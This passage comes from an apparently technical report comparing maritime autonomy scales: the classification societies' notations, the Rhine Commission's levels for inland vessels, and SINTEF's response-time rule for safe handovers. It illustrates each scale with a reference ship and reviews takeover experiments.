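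The notations no longer have the 2018 levels' separate step for a system that acts after a human has acknowledged the action. Such a system presumably counts as decision support, since the operator still makes the decision. The notations also have a separate category for remote control, although it mainly describes where people are, which the location of control already records. This category therefore cannot be combined with control from on board. If an operator ashore steers with a computer's advice, either "remote control" or "decision support, off-ship" would be a reasonable description.

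DNV ties its notations to requirements more directly than Lloyd's Register ties its levels. Owners follow the guideline's risk-based process, which examines the operating concept first and then the individual systems. They must also meet functional requirements, which DNV says vary with the system and the notation. In general, a ship with an AROS notation must be able to respond to abnormal events, and to monitor and respond to incidents that could harm people, the environment or the ship.

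DNV deliberately kept the risk-based part broad because fixed requirements cannot cover every new design. A ship with a notation still needs permission to sail from the flag and coastal states, including under the code that IMO adopted in 2026. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Kasimatis expects case-by-case approval to continue, with DNV's notations and guidelines helping owners show that a project meets the code's goals.

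### The reference ship on the three scales

The table places the reference ship on each scale for two parts of its voyage. It applies the definitions by analogy where a society wrote them for other vessels, as Lloyd's Register did for craft that can sail without people.

| Scale | Night passage, with the crew asleep | Port approach, with an operator ashore steering |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's Register | AL5, because the system makes every decision and people supervise only part of the voyage; AL6 if the night counts as a separate mission | AL0, because a human does everything; AL1 or AL2 if a computer gives advice |
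| Bureau Veritas, automation | A4, because nobody supervises and the system alerts people only in an emergency | A1, because the operator decides and acts but is not on board, as A0 requires |
| Bureau Veritas, control | Crew available on board to respond to alarms; no active remote control | Active remote control; crew available on board |
| DNV, 2018 levels for navigation | SC, because the crew can override the system once awake | M, because a human steers; DS if a computer gives advice |
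| DNV, AROS categories for navigation | Full autonomy, on board, because nobody is awake to follow the system's intentions | Remote control, off-ship; hybrid if the crew's standby role counts as control |

At night, when the crew is asleep, the ship is at the top of Bureau Veritas's scale and DNV's AROS categories, but one step below the top of Lloyd's Register's scale and DNV's 2018 levels. DNV's two systems give different results because the 2018 classification depends on whether a human can override the automation, while the AROS description of supervised autonomy also includes an operator who receives information in real time. A sleeping crew can override the automation, at least after an alarm, but does not receive information in real time.

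Several placements could change with further facts. If the ship displays every course change on a screen on the empty bridge, one surveyor might choose A3 because the system always informs the human, while another might choose A4 because nobody reads the screen or supervises the system. A4 is also doubtful if the ship regularly needs to wake the crew, because an A4 system should not need human intervention under its defined conditions.

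A more serious gap is that no placement in the table depends on how long the crew needs to respond. Two ships might have sleeping crews that each need 20 minutes to take over, with radar that gives 30 minutes' warning of a possible collision on the first ship and ten on the second. Both ships would have the same ratings at night, but only the first crew could take over in time. The level does not show this difference, though surveyors may discover it when they assess the risks.

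All three societies accept that one vessel can contain systems at different levels, and their schemes differ mainly in what the summary rating shows. Lloyd's Register's single level, such as "AL5", describes the ship's most automated system, or perhaps its most important one, but doesn't show whether people or machines look after the engines. Bureau Veritas's ratings also show whether anyone is available to help. DNV's ratings show which function the owner has automated, but don't give an insurer or port authority a single measure of how autonomous the ship is.

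There is no good way to combine the ratings for separate functions into a single rating for the ship. The highest rating would make the reference ship sound fully autonomous because of its navigation, even if people still handled all the cargo and fought the fires. The lowest would hide that it sails unwatched at night. An average would treat navigation and cargo handling as interchangeable. For setting technical requirements, rating by function is the best of the three designs, because surveyors have to examine the functions separately anyway. It works better still when combined with Bureau Veritas's information about who is available and Lloyd's Register's assessment of what happens if the system fails.

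The ratings describe the ship before and after a handover, but not the handover itself. When the reference ship nears port, the operator ashore and the crew on board must both know who is steering. At every autonomy level, Lloyd's Register allows only one control station to control the craft at a time and requires the system to show clearly which one it is.

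## The Rhine Commission's six levels for inland vessels

The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine (CCNR) has a scale for only one function, the navigation of an inland vessel, while the classification societies rate many, from steering to firefighting. The commission is an international organisation in Strasbourg that sets rules for traffic, vessels and crews on the Rhine. Its member states are Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

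In October 2018 ministers from the five states called for more automation in inland shipping, and in December the commission adopted its first set of levels. According to the CCNR's *First international definition of levels of automation in inland navigation* (2018), inland shipping, unlike other modes of transport, had no international definition of these levels, although several research projects were already developing automated vessels. The commission wanted a common understanding of the levels before considering which kinds of automation needed new rules. It also wanted to allow for conditions particular to inland shipping, such as locks, low bridges and narrow, shallow channels.

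### The levels in the 2022 edition

The table condenses the CCNR's *International definition of levels of automation in inland navigation* (2022) and adds examples from the CCNR's *Explanatory note related to the international definition of levels of automation* (2022). The boatmaster is the person in command of an inland vessel. "Fallback" has the same meaning as in the car industry.

| Level | Command of the craft | Monitoring and responding | Fallback | Example |
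|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Boatmaster | Boatmaster | Boatmaster | Navigating with radar |
| 1, steering assistance | System steers, boatmaster does the rest | Boatmaster | Boatmaster | A regulator that holds a chosen rate of turn |
| 2, partial automation | System steers and controls propulsion, boatmaster does the rest | Boatmaster | Boatmaster | Advanced track guidance |
| 3, conditional automation | System, in a given context | System and boatmaster | Boatmaster | A system that steers and avoids collisions |
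| 4, high automation | System, in a given context | System | System | A canal stretch between two locks |
| 5, autonomous = full automation | System, without restriction | System | System | A river voyage, locks included |

The commission (CCNR) removed the first edition's column for remote control, explaining that remote control is not in itself automation. Either a person or a machine can send orders to the rudder, from on board or from shore. In a footnote, the commission now states that vessels at different levels may use remote control, but that the authorities may set extra conditions to keep them equally safe.

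### From one level to the next

At level 0 the boatmaster does all the work, even if a system gives warnings or occasionally intervenes. At level 1 a system steers using some information about the surroundings, though this information can be very limited. A rate-of-turn regulator, for example, takes no account of other vessels.

Level 2 adds control of propulsion to the steering control of level 1. Many vessels on the Rhine now have a track guidance assistant, or TGAIN, which steers along a preset line. A basic TGAIN that controls only the rudder is at level 1, and an advanced one that also controls the engine is at level 2. A collision warning doesn't raise the level, because the boatmaster still has to act on it.

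At level 3 the system avoids collisions itself. *Navigationshilfen in der Binnenschifffahrt ... aber sicher!*, a German leaflet for boatmasters, warns that the guide lines in a TGAIN never account for current traffic, so the boatmaster has to intervene when meeting or overtaking another vessel and choose how far to move off the line. A level 3 system would have to do this itself. DredgeWire's *Port of Rotterdam completes autonomous vessel pilot* describes a pilot project in the port of Rotterdam in which a system on the vessel *Letitia* detected other vessels and avoided them where necessary, while the master remained responsible and could intervene at any moment.

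In the first edition, level 3 was also where the boatmaster stopped monitoring and became only the fallback, as in the car scale. The second edition lists the boatmaster under monitoring at level 3 as well. The commission describes its changes as rather minor, but this one removes the role of a boatmaster who is only the fallback. The boatmaster now does at least some of the monitoring up to level 3, and from level 4 nobody has to monitor or stand by.

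The commission does not specify what the boatmaster must still watch at level 3. It may include the radio, since responding to the surroundings includes talking to the boatmasters of other vessels. It may also include the system itself, because the boatmaster must respond to system failures as well as to requests for help, and a failed system may be unable to send a request. This is a good reason to keep somebody watching, but it also means that a level 3 system frees the boatmaster for less other work than its name suggests. The older understanding persists in the CCNR's inventory of projects, which describes the boatmaster as "solely" a fallback in KoliBRI, a German project to develop a level 3 collision avoidance system.

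Level 4 requires two new abilities. The system must handle every traffic situation in its context without help, and it must detect its own failures and deal with them safely. A developer could achieve one without the other, so the commission considered splitting the level in two. It decided against this for the time being because there was too little experience with such systems.

Level 5 differs from level 4 only in having no restriction on context. In the commission's example of level 4, the system steers the vessel along a canal, but a person has to take it through the lock. If nobody comes, the system presumably has to be able to wait safely outside. A level 5 system would handle the lock too. The commission does not expect level 5 in the short to medium term, yet its inventory lists one completed project at that level. The Marine Litter Hunter, an uncrewed boat, collected floating debris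 near the bridges at Temse in Belgium, with a supervisor who could help with unforeseen problems. Because it worked at a single site, it fits level 4 better.

### What the commission took from the car scale

As Rødseth and Wennersberg note, the structure comes from SAE's levels for cars. The commission kept the six levels, much of the wording, and the separate treatment of control, monitoring and fallback. It changed SAE's "dynamic driving task" to "dynamic navigation tasks", which include operating the anchor winches and raising or lowering the wheelhouse.

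The commission narrowed SAE's Level 1, which covers help with either steering or speed, to steering only. A device that adjusts engine power to save fuel but does not steer therefore has no obvious level. The commission also replaced the operational design domain with a "context", which can be a stretch of river, a lock or a convoy. The context includes the current, the weather, the water level, the clearance under bridges and the quality of the radio network.

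Because the level depends on the context, a vessel can have several levels during one voyage. The commission calls the highest of these the maximum level. Some pilot projects still had difficulty choosing a single number, and the inventory contains entries such as "2-3" and "4+", although the only level above 4 is 5.

Like SAE, the commission prefers the word "automation". It uses "autonomous" only for level 5, much as Bureau Veritas uses it only for its own top level.

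### Does a car scale suit a barge?

The boundary between levels 1 and 2 suits a barge less well than a car, because dividing the rudder and the engine between a system and a person is awkward when each affects what the other can do. A driver can slow a car and still steer it. But a rudder works best in the flow from the propeller, so a boatmaster who cuts the power loses much of the steering, and a vessel going downstream keeps drifting with the current. KoliBRI's developers plan to avoid collisions by changing both track and speed.

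The boundary between steering and responding works better, and the commission was right to give the two tasks separate columns. Following a line is a continuous task that machines do well. Responding to traffic requires judgement well in advance, because a loaded barge may need hundreds of metres to stop and has little room to turn. The long stopping distance also makes a late request for help more dangerous than in a car, and the definition of level 3 sets no minimum warning time.

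A barge also needs a different fallback from a car, because stopping and anchoring may block the channel. The explanatory note describes fallbacks for a lost remote-control connection. Someone on board could take over, the vessel could sail to a safe place or drop anchor by itself, or a second, independent connection could replace the first.

The scale leaves out most other work on board, such as engine maintenance, firefighting and cargo handling, and a project may exclude mooring from its context. *Report on vision and roadmap on pathway for automation* (de Lisi, Boyer and colleagues, 2023), a study led by the commission's secretariat, therefore distinguishes automating a vessel's "command", meaning its course and speed, from automating its "operation", which also includes docking, unloading and refuelling. The levels mainly describe command, but the inventory also gives level 3 to CoboTank,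 a project to develop robots that help to handle liquid cargo at tank terminals.

The barge Watertruck XI sails on the Leuven-Dijle canal in Belgium with nobody on board. An operator ashore steers it, and its stated level is 2. Before it could pass through locks without a crew, the Flemish waterway authority required four phases of tests. In the first, a crew moored the barge in the lock with the engine off while engineers measured its movement and the pull on the lines. The crew then slackened the lines and used the engine to hold the barge in place, and later removed the lines. The last phase required fifteen successful passages with nobody on board. The tests were essential to sailing without a crew, but they did not change the barge's level.

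The level itself is also open to dispute. De Lisi and colleagues would put a vessel that people always steer from shore at "level 1 at best". An older inventory entry for Seafar, which supplies the remote control technology, lists trials with three similar barges, Watertruck VII, VIII and X, at level 4. A newer entry lists the same barges at level 2. The older figure may reflect what Seafar hoped to achieve, or the common assumption that a vessel with no crew aboard must be highly automated.

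### Pilot permits and traffic rules

De Lisi and colleagues report that a British code of practice for autonomous ships and the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe also refer to the levels. The commission planned to begin its rule-making with assistance systems at levels 1 to 3. However, the levels have little influence on its permit decisions.

A company that wants to test a vessel in a way that existing rules prohibit must apply to a national authority. Under the CCNR's *Procédure d’autorisation d’un projet pilote de navigation automatisée* (2024), a committee of the commission then examines the exemptions requested, the company's risk analysis and any measures that could make up for the exemptions. If the commission recommends the project, the national authority can issue the permit. The procedure mentions the levels only to illustrate the range of possible projects.

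In December 2025 the commission recommended six projects in which an operator ashore steers a vessel for part of the voyage. The CCNR's *Session d’automne 2025 Résolutions adoptées* (2025) sets out 25 conditions for one of them, the cargo vessel *Ernst Kramer*, and none mentions a level of automation. The vessel must carry the usual minimum crew. The boatmaster on board has authority over the operator ashore and must be able to take back control immediately at any time. If nobody in the wheelhouse responds to the watch alarm, a light comes on after three minutes, a sound after four and a general alarm after five. The project may not use the difficult stretch between Bingen and St. Goar. Every six months its operator must report, among other things, how often the boatmaster had to take over urgently and why.

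These conditions address what happens when remote control fails, which the level of automation only partly indicates. Schipper and Hijdra (2025), in *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, a study for the Dutch waterway authority, identify a complete loss of the data connection as a critical risk. They conclude that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an automatic mode that can hold a safe position or track. At levels 1 to 3, the fallback is a person, so if that person is ashore and the connection fails, the vessel has no fallback unless its designers have added one. The fallback column is therefore the most useful part of the scale for a permit authority.

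In June 2026 the commission recommended two more remotely operated vessels, *Progres* and *Freienstein*, the first that may carry dangerous goods. Both keep a full crew, according to the CCNR's *Plenary session spring 2026* (2026).

NavAuWall, a project in Belgium, aims to raise vessels from level 2 to level 3 so that one operator ashore can supervise three to six of them. The number of vessels an operator can handle depends on how much monitoring level 3 still requires. An operator who only answers requests for help might manage six, but having to notice failures the system does not report would make that much harder.

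The commission's most concrete new rule covers TGAINs, which are already common. They contributed to two serious accidents at locks, at Iffezheim on the Rhine and Müden on the Moselle, each causing about €5 million in damage. A temporary rule took effect on 1 June 2026, and the commission approved a permanent version ten days later. The boatmaster must stay in the wheelhouse while a TGAIN is on, confirm their presence at least every five minutes, and switch the device off before entering the approach to a lock.

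The temporary rule covers every device that automatically steers a vessel along a set track, whether or not it also controls the engine, so it applies at both level 1 and level 2. The boatmaster was already responsible for keeping watch at both levels, but the accidents suggest that assigning this duty did not ensure that anyone performed it. The five-minute check does not prove that the boatmaster is paying attention either. At 15 kilometres per hour, a barge travels 1.25 kilometres between checks, which is probably why the commission also banned the device near locks.

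### The reference ship on a river

On a night passage along a long stretch of the Rhine without locks, with the crew asleep, the reference ship would fit level 4 if the system could deal with every failure and reach a safe place by itself. If the system depended on waking the crew, no level would describe the ship properly. Such a ship can be at Level 3 on SAE's scale, but at the commission's level 3 the boatmaster is now expected to share the monitoring, which a sleeping boatmaster cannot do. The crew would be using a level 3 system outside its intended conditions. They would also be breaking the TGAIN rule if the system steered along a set track, because nobody would be in the wheelhouse to confirm their presence.

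On the approach to port, the ship would be at level 0 if the operator ashore did all the steering, or level 1 if a system helped with the rudder. The operator's location would not change the level, although it would determine which exemptions the ship needed. If the ship qualified for level 4 at night, its maximum level for the voyage would be 4, even though a person steered it through the busiest part.

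## Defining ship autonomy by response time

A crew can sleep safely only if the automation wakes them early enough to take over, and none of the scales described so far shows whether it can. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF, address this in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (2021) with a scale based on how long a person needs to take over and how long the automation can manage alone.

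They had a practical reason for doing so. They compared the approval guidelines of the Norwegian Maritime Authority and five classification societies and found that all but those of Bureau Veritas require the owner to state the geographic area where the ship will sail. An owner who moves a ship to another fjord may have to pay for a new approval, although nothing on board has changed. They proposed approving the operational envelope instead, described in general terms such as traffic, weather and the division of work between people and automation, so that the ship could sail wherever conditions stayed within it. Describing the envelope required specifying precisely who is in control and when.

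### Two times and one rule

The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest time an operator needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the operation safe without help. Both depend on circumstances. An officer responds faster from the mess room than from bed, and the same automation has a longer deadline on an empty sea than in a busy strait.

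Suppose that the automation raises an alarm at time zero. At worst, the operator is ready at T_MR and the automation stops being safe at T_DL. If T_MR comes first, the operator can take over without a gap. If T_DL comes first, nobody is safely in control for a period of T_MR − T_DL. Safe operation therefore requires

T_DL > T_MR.

The rule compares the slowest response with the shortest deadline, so a good average response is not enough to satisfy it.

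T_MR ends when the operator is ready to act, but a large ship then needs several minutes to turn or slow down. The deadline must therefore be the last moment at which a manoeuvre can still prevent a collision.

Under constrained autonomy, automation is in control only while it can call an operator early enough for a safe takeover. Rødseth and Wennersberg call the conditions in which this is possible the "constrained autonomy domain". It is smaller than the operational design domain, because the system must call the operator before it reaches the limit of its design conditions to leave time for a handover. Its size also depends on how ready the operator is to respond. With the same equipment, a ship has a larger constrained autonomy domain when an alert operator is on call than when the whole crew is asleep.

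Rødseth and colleagues give three reasons why this arrangement suits ships better than cars. Ships are expensive and can do great damage, so it is worth paying people to supervise them. Most merchant ships move slowly and have room to manoeuvre, which gives supervisors time to respond. Engineers can model rocks and weather, but they cannot know what the person steering another ship will do in a complicated encounter.

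### The SINTEF matrix

The 2021 proposal has four degrees of automation and four of human control:

| Degree | Automation | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low: T_DL = 0 | None: T_MR is infinite |
| 1 | Partial: T_DL > 0, but the system cannot calculate it | Available: T_MR is more than about 20 minutes |
| 2 | Constrained: T_DL > t, and the system can calculate it | Discontinuous: T_MR is more than about 1 minute |
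| 3 | Full: T_DL is infinite | Continuous: T_MR is about 0 |

The times for human control are approximate. They correspond to a sleeping crew and to people who are awake but busy with something else.

A constrained automation system can calculate how long it can cope and alert the operator in time, whereas the operator of a partial system has to guess when to return. The length of that period does not determine the level of automation, so a partial system might steer safely for an hour and a constrained one for only ten minutes.

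Combining the two scales gives a matrix with four possible states:

- **Operator exclusive:** the operator must be at the controls at all times.
- **Operator assisted:** the operator stays near the controls and may leave them briefly, but has to judge for how long.
- **Autonomous control:** the operator is away for a known period, and the automation can call them back in time.
- **Full autonomy:** nobody is at the controls, and the automation can handle every expected event.

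The entries below follow from these definitions.

| Automation | Continuous control | Discontinuous control | Available control | No human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Operator exclusive | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Partial | Operator assisted | Operator assisted, for short absences | Impossible | Impossible |
| Constrained | Safe, but the operator could leave | Autonomous control, if T_DL > T_MR | Autonomous control, if T_DL > T_MR | Impossible |
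| Full | Safe, but nobody is needed | Full autonomy | Full autonomy | Full autonomy |

"Impossible" here means that the automation cannot cover the operator's absence. An owner could still run a ship that way, as in the Bureau Veritas combination where a system waits for confirmation from an empty bridge. The Bureau Veritas ratings had no rule to exclude such combinations, but the matrix does.

A ship's position in the matrix changes during a voyage. Rødseth and colleagues give the example of a ship much like the reference ship. On a calm night with nobody on the bridge, it combines constrained automation with available control. In port, with a full bridge team, it combines low automation with continuous control. When an operator ashore steers the reference ship, the state is also operator exclusive, because the matrix uses the highest degree of control, whether on board or ashore.

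They also suggest reducing the four states to two for ships under continuous supervision from a remote operations centre. Operator exclusive becomes a case of operator assisted in which the operator should never leave, and full autonomy becomes a case of autonomous control with a very long deadline. The two remaining states differ in whether the operator or the automation has to keep watch.

### The reference ship in minutes

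Whether the reference ship's night passage counts as autonomous control depends on the following figures, all of which are assumptions. The ship and an oncoming vessel each sail at 15 knots, so they approach each other at 30 knots. The radar picks up the other vessel at 12 nautical miles, and the automation immediately detects that it needs help. The crew needs 20 minutes to take over.

The two ships would meet after 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. If the manoeuvre takes 5 minutes, it has to start within 19 minutes. The crew would need 20 minutes to be ready to act, so the rule fails even though they would be ready before the collision.

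| Detection distance | Time until the ships meet | Deadline, with 5 minutes for the manoeuvre | Sleeping crew (20 minutes) | Alert operator (1 minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nautical miles | 24 minutes | 19 minutes | Fails by 1 minute | Passes with 18 minutes to spare |
| 6 nautical miles | 12 minutes | 7 minutes | Fails by 13 minutes | Passes with 6 minutes to spare |

The sleeping crew would need a detection distance of more than 12.5 nautical miles. The ship could instead slow down a little at night, since a detection distance of 12 miles satisfies the rule for any closing speed below 28.8 knots. The alert operator needs only a little more than 3 miles, so having an operator on call ashore could improve the safety of the night passage more than a somewhat better radar would.

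The calculation overstates the time available because it counts from detection, but in practice response time starts at the alarm. If the system needs two minutes to work out the other vessel's course before raising the alarm, the deadline at 12 miles falls from 19 minutes to 17. If it first spends ten minutes trying to avoid the vessel by itself, nine minutes remain.

*Learning to Swim* (Ugé and Hochgeschurz, 2021) describes B ZERO, a project that set limits of this kind. The project aimed to leave a ship's bridge unwatched for eight hours while the crew stayed on board. Under its preliminary limits, the system calls an officer if another vessel is due to pass within 1.5 nautical miles in at most 12 minutes and the ship has to give way. If the other vessel has to give way, the limit is 15 minutes. The officer then either picks one of the system's suggested manoeuvres or takes over the watch.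 With five minutes reserved for the manoeuvre, the 12-minute limit leaves the officer seven minutes to respond. That is probably enough for an officer who is awake nearby, but far too little for a crew that needs 20 minutes.

B ZERO also requires an immediate takeover if the radar, satellite positioning, propulsion or steering gear fails. Such failures may come without warning, so the system cannot call anyone in advance. The deadline is then how long the ship stays safe after the failure. A ship without steering might drift safely for hours on an empty ocean, but it might have only minutes near a reef. A designer has to calculate the deadline for failures as well as for traffic, and use the shorter one.

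### From programmable limits to ISO/TS 23860

In their 2018 paper on merchant ships, Rødseth and colleagues described constrained autonomy as a set of programmable limits, such as how far a ship may depart from its planned speed or track before it has to alert someone. The concept did not yet depend on comparing two times. They expected the limits to make the ship more predictable and to protect it from attackers who might fake a risk of collision to push it off course.

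Rødseth's *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors*, published later that year in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, added the time element. It separates five degrees of automation by how much a human needs to be present at the controls. On this measure, the first four of Sheridan's ten levels fall into a single degree, because a human has to be available throughout to make the final decision.

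In that version, the operator has a fixed maximum time to respond, called the "operator command latency". If nobody responds in that time, the ship enters a fallback state by itself. The automation may stay in control only if every situation that could next require a human would remain safe for longer than this latency. The 2021 rule is a simpler form of the same comparison, where T_DL is the lifetime of the situation and T_MR is the latency.

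Rødseth saw two further benefits, the first of which was easier testing. Engineers cannot test collision avoidance in every possible encounter, and with machine learning they may not know in advance where the system's abilities end. If the system hands rare and complicated cases to a person, engineers have fewer conditions to test. But Rødseth cautioned that it was not yet clear how easy it would be to identify suitable limits.

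The second benefit was that operators would not have to watch the screen between alarms. People who watch a screen for hours while nothing happens lose track of the situation. An early alarm gives an operator time to build a fresh understanding of it. Rødseth thought this reasonable but acknowledged that neither he nor his team had tested it.

Much of this framework entered ISO/TS 23860, the international vocabulary for autonomous ships in ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2022). An informative annex combines degrees of automation with degrees of human control. ISO advises against using "autonomous" alone and recommends specifying which processes are autonomous, and for what period or under what conditions. By this advice, "the reference ship is autonomous" is too vague, but "its navigation is autonomous at night in open water, while the crew can respond in time" is acceptable.

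The vocabulary also names four ways in which operators can be involved:

- **Monitoring:** they watch without influencing any necessary process.
- **Strategic control:** they give general instructions for the fleet, like a master's standing orders.
- **Tactical control:** they influence the automation's conclusions, for example by changing the minimum passing distance and letting the system plan the manoeuvre.
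- **Direct control:** they set a particular function or value, such as a waypoint.

These modes describe what an operator does, much as Sheridan and Verplank's levels do. ISO keeps the modes separate from autonomy. An operator may monitor a ship whether a person or the automation is in control.

ISO published the document as a technical specification instead of a full standard because the field was still developing. ISO has since closed a review of it, and the 2022 edition remains the published version. IMO's 2026 code for autonomous ships has its own definitions.

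### Whether autonomy has degrees

Over five years, Rødseth changed position on whether autonomy is a matter of degree. In 2018, Rødseth and colleagues described automation and autonomy as regions in a continuum, with no clear criterion for telling them apart. In *Levels of autonomy for ships* (2022), Rødseth still derived practical levels from the matrix, based on how owners were likely to organise crews on board and ashore. In 2023, Rødseth and Wennersberg concluded that autonomy is either present or absent.

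As in the autopilot example, the operator is in control if they have to keep watching, and otherwise the automation is. Because only one of them can be in control at any moment, the 2023 paper replaces degrees of autonomy with three "cooperation modes" (operator exclusive, operator assisted and constrained autonomous), of which only the last is autonomous.

Full autonomy would be a fourth mode, but Rødseth and Wennersberg consider it unlikely for ships. Owners will want to supervise such valuable property, and once they are paying for a remote operations centre, it is usually cheaper to leave the hardest situations to its staff than to automate them. Components also fail eventually, and somebody has to repair them or salvage the ship. These are good reasons, but their argument that a ship taking instructions about its task cannot be fully autonomous is less convincing. Their own 2021 definition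 is based on how long the automation can keep the ship safe, and a new destination does not shorten that time.

One argument for grading autonomy is that a yes-or-no answer hides differences between ships. One ship may be able to sail unattended only in daylight, calm weather and light traffic, while another can do so in almost any conditions. Both navigate autonomously some of the time, but a buyer would not consider them equal. Ugé and Hochgeschurz concluded that autonomy has grades while writing the limits for B ZERO. They regard a system with tighter limits as less autonomous because it may do less alone.

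They propose to measure it with spider charts, on which each condition has its own axis and the scores form a polygon. Separate charts cover the environment, the traffic and the ship. The area of each polygon determines a category from one to five, and a fourth chart combines the three categories into a level of autonomy.

This method captures more than IMO's four degrees, but the area of a polygon is a questionable measure because it can depend on the order of the axes. On a five-axis chart with two scores of 5 and three scores of 1, the polygon is about 76 per cent larger if the two high scores are next to each other than if they are apart, even though the ship is the same. This problem affects the environment chart, which has five axes, including wave height, wind speed and visibility. It does not affect the traffic chart, which has three axes that are all next to each other.

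*Levels of automation in maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS)* (Poornikoo and Øvergård, 2022) applies fuzzy logic to the levels. In fuzzy logic, something can belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. This could help with vague boundaries such as the one at Lloyd's Register's AL5, where supervision is "rare". Supervision once an hour might count as rare to a degree of 0.2 and supervision once a week to a degree of 0.9, so one extra check would not move a ship a whole level. But someone has to choose those values, and different values could change the result.

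Neither kind of grade is much help to an officer deciding whether it is safe to sleep. If the reference ship were "0.7 autonomous", the officer would still need to know whether the alarm would come in time to respond. Rødseth and Wennersberg are right that the answer must be yes or no when deciding who has to keep watch.

The yes-or-no answer still depends on quantities that vary by degree. At a detection distance of 6 nautical miles, the alert operator has six minutes to spare, and at 12 miles, eighteen. The second arrangement is safer, although both count as autonomous. The evidence for the answer also varies, because ISO's definition requires verification and a system can pass ten tests or ten thousand. Rødseth and Wennersberg accept that ships differ in functions and conditions, but doubt that a numerical scale can easily measure the differences. It seems best to give a yes-or-no answer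 for each function and set of conditions and state the margin in minutes beside it, because a single grade for the whole ship would hide both.

### How long a takeover takes

The rule is useful only if someone can determine both times. Rødseth and Wennersberg inferred rather than measured their figure of less than a minute for remote operators. They based it on experiments with car drivers, studies of how operators understand a ship's situation, and the control room proposed in the MUNIN project. They stressed that ships differ from cars and that an exact figure was not yet possible.

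Experiments at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology have since tested takeovers from a control room on land. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) used a simulator of milliAmpere2, a small passenger ferry built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. The 32 participants were 16 licensed navigators and 16 people who regularly played video games. In the test scenario, the ferry stopped to let one boat pass, and a second boat would then hit it unless the participant took over.

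The researchers varied five conditions:

- whether the participant was a navigator or a gamer;
- whether the participant had monitored the ferry for 5 or 30 minutes beforehand;
- whether there was one ferry in light traffic or three in heavy traffic;
- whether there were 20 or 60 seconds before the collision;
- whether the system gave a warning.

The available time had the largest effect on takeovers, followed by the number of ferries and amount of traffic, and then the warning. Experience made no significant difference. The boats collided before the participant took over in ten sessions, and afterwards in three more. Cheng and colleagues used these results to build a statistical model, which estimates a 0.31 probability of a failed takeover with three ferries and heavy traffic.

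*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same experiment. Each participant first responded to a critical event that the automation had detected, and then had to detect one without its help. Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels, had only 20 seconds to respond, or lacked decision support. Thirty minutes of monitoring made them more bored but had little effect on their performance.

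These results cast some doubt on "less than a minute" as a general figure. Performance declined with three ships, and the MUNIN control room gives each operator up to six. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, also thinks one operator will probably oversee several ships on long ocean passages. An owner who wants to assign more ships to an operator should therefore measure the response time again.

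But the experiment only tested whether people could cope with 20 or 60 seconds, so it did not measure T_MR itself. The vessel was only 8.4 metres long and moved at 3 knots. With a coastal container ship, there is usually more time before a collision, but the ship responds far more slowly to the controls.

*Features of the time required by navigator to respond to emergency* (Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues, 2025) examined how navigators on board respond when they must suddenly take over. A whiteboard hid the display from students, officers and captains until the scenario began, when they had to avoid another vessel. Among those who avoided a collision, the students and officers acted relatively quickly. They judged that they had too little time to understand the situation, so they first tried to gain time and distance. The captains took longer because they assessed the situation before acting.

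T_MR is harder to measure because it includes the time needed to understand the situation, so it does not necessarily end with the operator's first action. A student who turns the ship away at once may react quickly without knowing what is happening. Timing only the first movement of the controls would make the student seem readier to take over than the captain.

*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela et al., 2025) has the best figures for people who first have to get to the bridge. It treats an ordinary ship as an autonomous system from its captain's point of view, since the ship sails without the captain until an officer calls for help. In a survey, 47 qualified masters said how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation. Their answers averaged 2.9 minutes for an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, but the longest were 10 and 30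 minutes respectively.

The masters also estimated how much time had been available, which is close to a response deadline. In their most stressful calls, they needed 3.1 minutes on average and had 8.1 minutes available, so the average T_DL was longer than the average T_MR. But the rule concerns the slowest response, and a master who needed 10 minutes would have been too late for an average stressful call. The reference ship has a deadline of 19 minutes at 12 nautical miles, so even the slowest emergency response would be fast enough. At 6 nautical miles the deadline is 7 minutes, and the slowest response would be too late.

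The average of about three minutes does not show that SINTEF's 20 minutes is too cautious, because the masters were recalling past events and many may have been awake when the call came. They also usually had an officer on the bridge to explain the problem. In 37 stressful calls, masters rated the officer's handover effective in 27 and the bridge alarms effective in 18. On the reference ship, the bridge would be empty at night, so the crew would depend on the alarms and might need longer. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that unsafe actions by operators were concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

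A maximum response time would be difficult to establish even with a much better experiment. If 60 operators in a row take over within a minute, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that fewer than one takeover in a thousand fails, researchers would need about 3,000 takeovers without a failure. A regulator will probably have to accept a response time that operators almost always achieve and require a safeguard for the remaining cases.

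### Calculating the deadline

The response deadline is a forecast, and it can be wrong even if the automation works perfectly. The 19 minutes in the reference ship's example are correct only if the other vessel holds its course and speed. If a vessel that was going to pass safely turns towards the ship at 3 nautical miles, and the closing speed is still 30 knots, they will meet in six minutes. Allowing five minutes for the manoeuvre leaves one minute to respond. The radar may also detect a small fishing boat much later than a container ship.

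Designers can allow for this by assuming that other vessels may turn or speed up, but this shortens the deadline and shrinks the constrained autonomy domain. The system will also call people more often. A crew woken for every vessel that might turn towards the ship will get little sleep and may start to ignore the alarm. If designers instead assume that other vessels will behave predictably, the crew will sleep better but have less protection when a vessel does something unexpected.

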